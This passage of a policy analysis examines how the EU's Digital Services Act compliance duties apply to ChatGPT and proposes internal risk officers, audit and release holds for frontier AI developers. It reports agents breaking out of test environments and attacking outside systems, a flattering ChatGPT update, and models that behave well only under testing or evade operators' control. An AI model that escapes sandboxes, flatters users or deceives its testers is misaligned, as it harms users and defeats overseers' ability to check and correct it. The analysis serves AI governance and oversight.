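|---|---|---|
| The company delays or changes a feature in the EU because of a systemic risk | Users and journalists, by comparing versions | Another law, such as the GDPR, or a technical problem |
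| A new feature appears in the next risk assessment with its own analysis | Anyone who compares the published report with product announcements | A regulator had already asked about it |
| The company withdraws a harmful feature before an investigation or scandal | Researchers and users | Few people used it |
| Pre-launch assessments reach the Commission before the release date | The Commission | The provider files one for everything, however trivial |
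| An independent measure of harm falls after the company adds a safeguard | Researchers with access to data | Users changed their behaviour |
| Heads of compliance stay in post for years | The Commission, which receives their details | A comfortable head who never objects |

Decisions that require the company to give something up deserve the most weight. Holding back a popular feature for two months is stronger evidence than publishing a longer risk assessment, which takes little effort. Several such sacrifices over a few years, on different risks and before any regulator asked, would be hard to explain unless somebody inside the company had influence.

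A provider can produce stronger evidence itself. Platforms routinely test product changes on random groups of users, and they could test their compliance reviews in a similar way. Of the 200 changes that reach Fernway's compliance officers each year, 40 get a full review and 160 do not. The officers could choose 40 of those 160 at random and give them a full review too. They would still fully review every change they consider dangerous.

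Six months after each release, Fernway would check which changes had caused a serious complaint or needed an urgent fix. The people judging the complaints should not know which changes had been reviewed. Suppose four of the 40 extra reviewed changes (10%) and 24 of the other 120 (20%) had such problems. After one year, that gap could still be due to chance, but the same rates over two years would be fairly convincing. At three days per review, the experiment would take 120 working days a year, a little over half of one officer's time. It would measure only the value of reviewing borderline changes.

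## Applying Article 41 to ChatGPT

OpenAI must have a compliance function for ChatGPT by January 2027, so the evidence on what makes these functions work now matters to an AI developer as well as to social networks and online shops. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to face the DSA's top tier of duties, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI already has a board committee on safety, a written framework for assessing new models and agreements with outside assessors. Very little of this can count towards Article 41, because OpenAI set most of it up to prevent catastrophes, while the DSA mostly concerns how a service affects its ordinary users.

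### Why the law treats ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. That figure is only for ChatGPT's search function (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), so the chatbot as a whole must have more.

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and returns results "in any format". The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", because it answers prompts partly by searching the web, and concluded that it meets the definition (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI was in a poor position to disagree, because its own DSA transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines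 since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

The Commission could have tried to designate ChatGPT as an online platform instead. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that OpenAI might have welcomed this, because platforms have a "safe harbour" from liability for material their users upload. Designating ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content.

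The search-engine classification also gives the compliance officers fewer rules to monitor. According to Rijo's *Explaining VLOSE* (2026), the DSA's rules for online platforms, such as the duty to label each advertisement, do not apply to search engines. The duty to keep a public archive of advertisements still applies to them.

Some lawyers doubted that the DSA covered ChatGPT. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that it did not seem to fit any of the three kinds of intermediary, which transmit information, store it temporarily or host it. An intermediary passes on what other people have written, whereas a language model composes its own answer. This objection is fairly strong for answers that draw only on the model's training, but weaker when ChatGPT fetches web pages and cites them, which is the function the Commission relied on.

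A more practical objection is that the designation may cover too little. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that a request to name the local candidates in an election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two.

The better reading is that the risk assessment has to cover both search and chat. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. There is also a practical reason. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports, though not in connection with this question, that users no longer have to choose a search mode because ChatGPT determines when a query needs the live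 web. A conversation about an election can therefore move in and out of search several times without the user asking for it. An officer who assessed only the search answers would be separating parts of the service that users can't tell apart.

OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging. But Snapchat users know which of the two they are using, while ChatGPT users may not know which function they are using. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, OpenAI's compliance officers should cover the whole chatbot and record their reasons for leaving anything out.

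### The deadline and OpenAI's preparations

The European Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, while The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts it at the end of December. OpenAI would be wise to treat 31 December as the deadline for both its first risk assessment and its compliance function.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in August that the company was preparing to meet the requirements. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that OpenAI did not contest the search-engine label. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has. The deadline for a challenge was two months and ten days from notification, so it probably passed around 10 November, although a case filed at the last moment could take some weeks to become public.

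Two job advertisements show some preparation by OpenAI. *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* advertises a post in San Francisco for a lawyer to lead legal work on the DSA, the EU's AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, at $330,000 to $366,000 a year plus shares. *Regulatory Operations Analyst* (2026) advertised a post in Dublin in January, more than seven months before the designation, at €142,000 to €180,000 plus shares.

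Neither post is the head of compliance. The lawyer would design compliance programmes and help product teams "move quickly while managing risk responsibly". That is useful advice to the first line, but a head of compliance has to judge the result. The Dublin post is in the Go To Market department, which is the commercial side of the business and therefore an operational function. OpenAI may well have chosen a head already without announcing it, since Article 41 requires it to give the name only to the regulators.

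### The Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI Ireland Limited issues ChatGPT's transparency reports under the DSA, so it is presumably the provider. If so, its board is the management body to which the head of compliance must report.

The people with power over OpenAI's models sit elsewhere, on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the foundation that controls the group. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes how the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's risk management. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技, reports that the committee has the final say on releasing new models and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it.

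OpenAI has a board committee that can stop a release, which is more than most platforms have. But the committee belongs to a different legal entity from the Irish provider, so OpenAI needs the same arrangement as other groups with an Irish provider. The head of compliance should report to the Irish board, with a second reporting line to the committee, and a written agreement should let the Irish board keep a model or feature out of the EU.

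The committee is also unlikely to have much time for the DSA. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined it in September 2026 because he sees a meaningful risk that people will catastrophically lose control of AI very soon. A committee with that on its agenda may not look closely at how ChatGPT chooses news sources before a Dutch election, which is work that falls to the Irish directors.

### Who will tell the head of compliance

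Much of OpenAI's value depends on ChatGPT, so the case for paying the head of compliance in cash rather than shares is stronger there than at a company with many products.

The head of compliance will also depend on safety researchers, who tend to notice a model's faults first, and that part of OpenAI has been unsettled. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that month, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains.

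OpenAI also dismissed three safety and alignment employees, who then wrote an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety there. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the company still allows. They acknowledge that other accounts are circulating, and theirs is only one side of a dispute. Still, if researchers are afraid to speak, the compliance function will be less effective, even though none of them works in it. Article 41 does not protect a researcher who passes on a worrying result. OpenAI's charter for the function should therefore let any employee speak to a compliance officer in confidence, and require the head of compliance to report any sign of retaliation to the board.

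### Adding the DSA to the release process

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests new models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it requires before releasing them. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers few of the risks in Article 34, mainly those to public security and public health. It was not designed to address harm to minors, emotional dependence on a chatbot or news sites' loss of readers. The first version tracked persuasion, the category closest to the election risks covered by the DSA, but OpenAI dropped that category in 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies. A model can therefore pass every test in the framework and still need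 a pre-launch risk assessment under the DSA.

The framework is useful to the compliance officers mainly because it already provides a point at which a release can be stopped. OpenAI has stopped a model at or near that point. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This shows that management will sometimes accept a delay, but not what would happen if a compliance officer in Dublin asked for one and management disagreed.

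OpenAI has to decide which changes are likely to have a "critical impact". A new default model changes nearly every answer users get, so it should always have its own assessment. Smaller updates are harder to judge. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it went ahead because the people who tried the update liked it.

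Article 41 did not apply then, but the episode is the kind of case it is meant to address. The testers had a doubt but no independent officer to take it to. An officer with the power to delay the launch could have asked for another test, such as one of how the model responded to people who described a mental health crisis. Positive user ratings would not have resolved the doubt, because people can like answers that are bad for them.

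OpenAI's launch form could send a change to the officers if it does any of the following:

- replaces the default model or changes how readily it agrees with users;
- lets ChatGPT remember more about a person;
- changes which sources it searches or cites;
- alters what under-18s can do;
- gives advertisers a new way to choose where their advertisements appear.

A hold in the EU would not have to stop a release elsewhere, because OpenAI could leave EU users on the previous model. It has staggered launches before, as in 2024, when ChatGPT's advanced voice mode reached EU subscribers about a month after US subscribers.

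Advertising will be an early test. Olaizola Rosenblat reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. OpenAI did not yet have to assess the risks before launch, so its first yearly assessment has to cover them. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant, and somebody could presumably use these to reach people discussing an illness. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the hints included in the public archive but expects that OpenAI may resist, since the DSA requires disclosure where an advertisement targets particular *groups* of users.

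The head of compliance should put that question to the Irish board before the archive opens and have someone outside the advertising team test it. X was fined partly because its archive was slow and incomplete.

### The outside assessors and the first audit

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs a good deal:

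- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
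- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these can count as the compliance function. The assessors are outsiders on short projects, and nobody has asked them to monitor compliance with the DSA. They will also look mostly at the wrong stage for this purpose, since the first assessments focus on training and internal use, according to OpenAI's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

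Their findings could still be good evidence. If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests often miss manipulation, a risk assessment that relies on those tests understates the risk, and the compliance officers should send it back. They should ask for all four organisations' results, including any parts that OpenAI removes before publication.

The assessments also cannot replace the independent audit. A DSA auditor has a legal right of access to data, premises and staff that OpenAI cannot negotiate away, whereas OpenAI decides by agreement what each assessor may see. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees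 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This is a reasonable start for a voluntary pilot, even if Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

OpenAI should be careful about later hiring one of the four as its DSA auditor. The DSA excludes a firm that has, in the previous twelve months, provided the company with other services related to the matters being audited, and a review of ChatGPT's tests for manipulation comes close to being such a service.

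If OpenAI's duties start around 1 January 2027, its first audit report is due by about the end of that year, and the public may not see the report or the first risk assessment until spring 2028.

Auditing ChatGPT takes some preparation that auditing a social network does not. An auditor who arrives in September will want to know how ChatGPT behaved in February, but OpenAI may have retired that model by then. OpenAI should therefore keep a working copy of each default model, with its instructions and search settings, until the audit is over. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different days, so one good answer proves little. If ChatGPT gives a wrong polling date in 2% of answers, an auditor would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

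### Training, internal use and stolen models

The duty covers ChatGPT and its effects in the EU, including how the model behaves when people use it, such as giving false answers, bad advice to a teenager or one-sided sources. It also applies indirectly to training. If ChatGPT flatters people because of how OpenAI rewarded it in training, the compliance officers can ask how that happened and press for a change, because Article 34 covers the design of the service as well as its use.

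But Article 41 does not by itself give them any say over a model that OpenAI trains and never puts into ChatGPT. Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 were of this kind. CNMO科技 describes several cases in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and entered outside systems without the researchers' permission, and NPR mentions an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Even a perfect compliance function for ChatGPT might have had no duty to look at these experiments.

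Article 41 also wouldn't cover the harm if somebody stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran a copy without safeguards, because that harm would come from the thief's service. Nor does it cover OpenAI's sales of its models to other businesses, unless the customer has a very large service of its own.

The AI Act already addresses some of these risks through its own duties for developers of the most capable models, which the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out. Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface told The Straits Times that the DSA could widen the scope of OpenAI's risk management beyond what the AI Act requires. That seems right for harms such as those to elections and minors. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office has had sole supervision of AI systems built into a designated service since July 2026, according to Rijo. OpenAI's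 compliance officers may therefore have to deal with two parts of the Commission about the same model.

### AI at companies that already have the function

Google, Meta, Microsoft and X have had compliance functions since 2023, because the Commission designated their platforms or search engines. All four, or their groups, also develop AI models. What these functions cover depends on where the AI appears.

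| Company | AI within a designated service | AI outside one |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI Overviews, the written summaries in Google Search | The Gemini app |
| Meta | Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram | The separate Meta AI app |
| Microsoft | AI-written answers in Bing | Copilot in Word and Excel |
| X | Grok's functions on X | The separate Grok app |

There is little doubt about the middle column, because Recital 118 of the AI Act describes AI models embedded in a very large service as subject to the DSA's risk management rules. The Commission acted on the same view in March 2024, when it asked Bing, Google Search and six platforms how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is also using the DSA's right to access data to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

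In practice the officers may not have carried out their whole remit. X's failure to assess Grok, which the Commission is investigating, is the obvious warning sign. WhatsApp is a harder case because the Commission designated it for its broadcasting feature, Channels, and not for private messaging, but people talk to Meta AI in what looks like a private chat. Meta could argue that the assistant is outside the designated service, and OpenAI could make a similar argument about conversation in ChatGPT.

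The right-hand column can change quickly. If the Gemini app searches the web for 45 million Europeans a month, the Commission could designate it for the same reasons it designated ChatGPT, and Google Ireland's compliance officers would have a sixth service to monitor. Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world, but the company has no designated service, so Article 41 doesn't require it to have a compliance function.

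## Writing a similar duty for AI developers

A legislature that wanted every leading AI developer to have an independent officer with access to the board would need a new law, but its drafters could build on existing texts. The EU has a detailed one on who should manage risk inside an AI developer, and California and New York have vaguer ones.

### What AI developers must already do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The term covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so it is narrower than the DSA's list. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, deals with internal roles. The Commission's power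 to enforce the Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities. A developer that assigns them as follows is presumed to have done enough.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Simpler version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the management body in its supervisory function, or another independent body | One member of the management body in its supervisory function |
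| Ownership, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive member of the management body who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | An executive member of the management body, with no express bar on running research or products |
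| Assurance that the rest is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The management body in its supervisory function reviews the work itself from time to time |

This is the three lines model with a board above it. It improves on Article 41 in two ways. It defines "management body" and specifies when the term means the supervisory side, and it calls for someone to do the work of internal audit.

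Commitment 8 is weaker on the second line. The chief risk officer has high rank, but the board doesn't have to approve that person's removal, so a developer could comply even if the chief executive could dismiss the officer. Only the assurance provider is expressly given a channel to the supervisory side. The risk officer's side also conducts the risk assessments, whereas Article 41's compliance officers do better to leave the assessments to others and judge the results.

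The rest of the commitment covers resources and culture. Developers must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is a sensible addition to Article 41's list, because an officer who can't rerun a test has to trust the team that ran it. Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The commitment lists signs of such a culture, but only as examples. One is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the commitment into a section that an imaginary developer could adopt.

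American state law requires less. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that support it. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments substituted this requirement for an earlier duty to designate senior compliance personnel. A developer with weak internal governance could comply with either clause by publishing an honest description of it.

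### Schuett's case for three lines and internal audit

The governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed this structure before the code existed. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the three lines model to AI companies, and his *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for the third line in particular.

The argument starts from the board's ignorance. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that account. Suppose the risk officer reports that a model passed its safety tests. Schuett gives four reasons why the tests might mislead:

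- the company never tested for some dangerous ability;
- results from a laboratory may not carry over to real use;
- the people who ran the tests also built the model and want to release it;
- a model capable of deception might behave well only while someone is testing it.

Internal auditors could look for each of these. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Such frameworks contain promises to pause if safeguards are inadequate, and since a pause would be extremely expensive, the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could also give worried employees somebody to approach who doesn't answer to management.

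Schuett concedes that internal audit causes friction, that executives can capture it, and that its value depends on the people doing it. The evidence that it works comes from other industries, where researchers have linked it to stronger controls and less fraud. No AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote, so nobody could directly test whether it works at one.

Schuett also left open how to set up an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address this with Commitment 8 in mind in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss what is happening technically. For example, Equifax, an American credit agency, had documented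 risk registers in 2017 but still failed to fix a known flaw that hackers then exploited. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.

Gomez and colleagues favour a head of internal audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay in the company, and the outsiders make the result more credible. Gomez and colleagues put a rapid review at six to eight weeks and cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days. An eight-week review would take up about half of that interval. This suggests that internal audit can check how release decisions are made, but the risk officers in the second line have to scrutinise each release.

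Few developers had committed to much of this by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score for risk governance was 20%. No framework described a central function coordinating all risk management, eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored highest on risk officers because it had a "Responsible Scaling Officer". That person also approved decisions on training and release, however, so it was unclear whether the post belonged to the first line or the second.

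The scores rate published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Anthropic has also since replaced its policy. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score shows a departure from those industries' practice rather than a measured increase in danger. But a company that adopted the best provision on each point from any of the 12 companies would score 75% on governance. This is a fair argument for legislation, since it suggests that good arrangements are feasible and that most companies don't adopt them voluntarily.

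### What to copy, change and drop

The table covers Article 41 and its gaps. "Risk function" and "head of risk" are better names than their DSA equivalents because the work is mostly judging dangers and only partly checking compliance with legal duties.

| Element | Article 41 | Verdict | Rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity bound | Provider of a service with 45 million EU users | Change | The company that trains the model and any parent that controls it |
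| Removal of the head | Management body approves, on any ground | Change | Non-executive directors approve, never because of the head's advice, and send the regulator their reasons |
| Access to the board | Head reports directly | Copy | The same, with regular meetings without executives |
| Officers' main task | "Ensuring" that effective measures are taken | Change | Test the work of others, object in writing and follow up |
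| Head's right to warn | Where risks "affect or may affect" the provider | Drop the condition | Any serious risk to anyone |
| Power to delay | None | Add | Up to ten working days, until the non-executive directors decide |
| Overruled objections | Nobody outside needs to know | Add | The company tells the regulator within three working days |
| Triggers for an assessment | Yearly, and before features with a "critical impact" (Article 34) | Change | Before internal use, new permissions or release, and after material change |
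| Expertise | Suitable qualifications and experience | Change | Staff who can run and interpret tests of models, with computing power to do it |
| Internal audit | Not required | Add | Auditors who report to the non-executive directors |
| Staff who report concerns | No protection | Add | No retaliation against any worker or contractor |
| Monitoring DSA codes and crisis protocols | One of six tasks | Drop | Monitor the developer's own published safety commitments |

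### Which developers and which directors

A user threshold can't work for an unreleased model, which has no users. SB 53's main duties instead apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a well-funded developer that uses its best model only internally and sells nothing.

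The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Letting the regulator raise the threshold, and also testing how close a model is to the most capable ones, would keep the number of companies covered small.

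A developer with 60 employees may still object that it can't afford a risk function, an audit function and a board committee. The code addresses this by letting one director do the overseeing and excusing small companies from having internal auditors. This is reasonable, because a small company has less to audit. Dropping the rule that the person who monitors risk must not run research is harder to justify, because keeping those jobs apart requires one extra person, whose salary a company training frontier models can afford.

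Capture by management is a problem at companies of every size. Schuett notes that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and the same would happen to a head of risk. Giving the decision on removal to non-executive directors, as the bank rule does, stops executives from using the crudest method, dismissal. It doesn't help if the head wants to be liked or hopes to run a product team in two years. A rule against moving straight into research or product management would help with a head who wants a product job. The law has to address the wish to be liked by making sure that somebody outside the company can see what the head does.

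### Delaying a release and telling the regulator

The new law should let the head of risk hold a launch for up to ten working days, as Fernway's launch rules do. If the directors haven't decided by then, the hold lapses and the company must treat the objection as overruled.

Developers will object that this slows them down in a race, and it will. Ten working days is two weeks, or about an eighth of the 110-day interval between major models. The delay does more harm if the company uses the model to speed up its own research, because it also holds back the work that follows. A foreign rival may not have to wait. Schuett replies that haste costs money too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That shows investors dislike embarrassing errors, but not that they would punish a hidden risk. A better reply is that the hold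 need not cover every use of the model. The head can let staff ask it questions while stopping it from changing the company's code.

The duty to report overruled objections also partly answers the argument that outside supervision matters more than any internal officer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, while AI regulators mostly receive summaries they can't verify. If a legislature could enact only one safeguard, it should choose a regulator with a right to inspect, because an officer on the company's payroll is a poor substitute for one.

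But the two aren't really alternatives. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators can demand detailed information only if they already know what to ask for and from whom. A regulator notified that the head of risk objected to a particular step, and that the directors went ahead, would know both.

Regulators will also be short of people. The experts behind the code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office. With 15 developers to supervise, that would be fewer than seven per company, too few to follow daily changes inside all of them. New York could try such a duty first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks,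 so it is familiar with the role of a risk officer, but it is less clear whether it has the power to require one at an AI developer.

To stop executives from keeping objections informal, the law should require the head to sign a quarterly statement listing the overruled objections or confirming there were none. People are more reluctant to sign something false than to leave something unwritten. The law should also make clear that a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the code does for reports of serious incidents.

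### Expertise, audit and staff who speak up

Schuett acknowledges that few people understand both AI and internal audit. Risk officers who can judge whether a test of a model is informative are also scarce. If 15 developers each needed eight such people, they would need 120 in total. Many of the best candidates already work on safety at the same companies, and moving them into the second line could leave the first line worse at making models safe.

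The shortage is a reason to design the function carefully rather than to do without it. Perhaps three of the eight need to be able to run tests, which brings the total number of people with that skill down to 45. The others can investigate incidents, follow up objections and deal with regulators. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in audit. Outside specialists can fill gaps.

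The objection best supported by the record of similar functions is that developers would treat the duty as a box-ticking exercise. Companies have often created compliance offices without changing much else. Schuett worries that developers will comply with their own safety frameworks only superficially.

The law can reduce the danger by requiring internal auditors to carry out specific checks beyond reviewing documents. Each year they should rerun a sample of the tests behind important decisions, compare the permissions the directors approved with those the model had, and find out what happened after each objection that was overruled. A company could still fake this, but it would have to falsify records, which takes more people and carries more risk than writing a policy and ignoring it.

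All of this depends on staff telling the officers what they see. Kwon and Casper report that SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates on the company's investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. SB 53's definition of protected employees is too narrow, because it may not cover an engineer who works on billing software and notices the company's model copying files it shouldn't touch. A new law should protect any worker or contractor who has reasonable grounds for concern, whether they report to the head of risk, the auditors, the directors or the regulator.

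### A model used only inside the company

Suppose an American developer called Calder has finished training a model called C7. Calder plans to release C7 in July, but wants 200 of its engineers to use it from 1 March to write code and run experiments for the next model. The version they would use has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals get in the way of research. This version could edit Calder's code and start training runs without anyone's approval. Kwon and Casper describe this combination of fewer safeguards and wider access as typical of internal use.

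Suppose a legislature had copied Articles 34 and 41 and replaced "very large online platform" with "AI developer". Calder would have an independent head of risk, a risk strategy approved by its board, and a yearly assessment due in August. This would be better than having nobody responsible for risk, partly because a head who heard about the plan could warn the directors.

But the copy would miss most of what matters in March. Calder would have to assess C7 early only if the company were "deploying" something with a critical impact. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that legal texts often use "deploy" in a way that could cover more than a public release. However, SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party, and Calder's lawyers would argue for that meaning. Article 34's list of risks, written for services with users, also has no entry for a model that evades its operators'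 control, although someone could try to fit that under public security. The head of the compliance function would also have no power to delay anything.

Under the rules in the table, the same months would go differently.

| Date | What happens at Calder |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The research team sends the head of risk an assessment of the planned internal use |
| 22 February | The head finds that the team tested C7 without the tools it will have, and places a hold on code editing and training runs |
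| 1 March | Engineers start using C7 to answer questions and read code, which the hold does not cover |
| 5 March | The non-executive directors allow code editing if a person reviews every change, and allow training runs despite the head's objection |
| 10 March | Calder sends the regulator the objection and the directors' reasons |
| Late March | C7 has improved enough to need a new assessment |

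The notice of 10 March has to contain enough for the regulator to judge whether to step in. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information that developers should disclose under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For Calder, that would mean C7's test results, the list of what C7 can do on the company's systems, the review of its code changes, and the directors' decision. The regulator doesn't have to approve anything, but it can ask why the directors thought training runs were safe.

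The late March assessment depends on how the law defines a material change. Calder's engineers keep training C7 on the company's own code, and its success rate on long research tasks rises by two percentage points a week, from 40% at the start of March. If the law ignored any single change of less than five points, no weekly change would count, and C7 would reach 60% by mid-May without a new assessment. If the law instead counts the total change since the last assessment, that total passes five points in the third week. Kwon and Casper identify the same weakness in existing laws, which largely let the developer decide when a series of small changes has become a large one.

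Existing law would give the authorities less information about C7. SB 53 requires Calder to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Use by 200 engineers over four months would surely qualify, but the law doesn't define the word, so a trial with 20 might not. California would then get a quarterly summary without the underlying test data.

The EU code's written requirements are stricter. A developer that signs the code may use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and must keep assessing them throughout development. But the detailed report to the AI Office is due only when the developer places the model on the market. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which could include internal use in the EU. Kwon and Casper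 still expect that, for models used only within the company, regulators will receive mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures.

The amended rules could still fail at Calder. If C7 could recognise tests and behaved well only during them, it might mislead the research team, the head of risk and the auditors. The research team might also quietly give C7 its permissions over a weekend without ever sending the assessment of 15 February. The head of risk would then have no chance to object, and the regulator would have no record to read, until one of the 200 engineers decided it was safe to report what the team had done.
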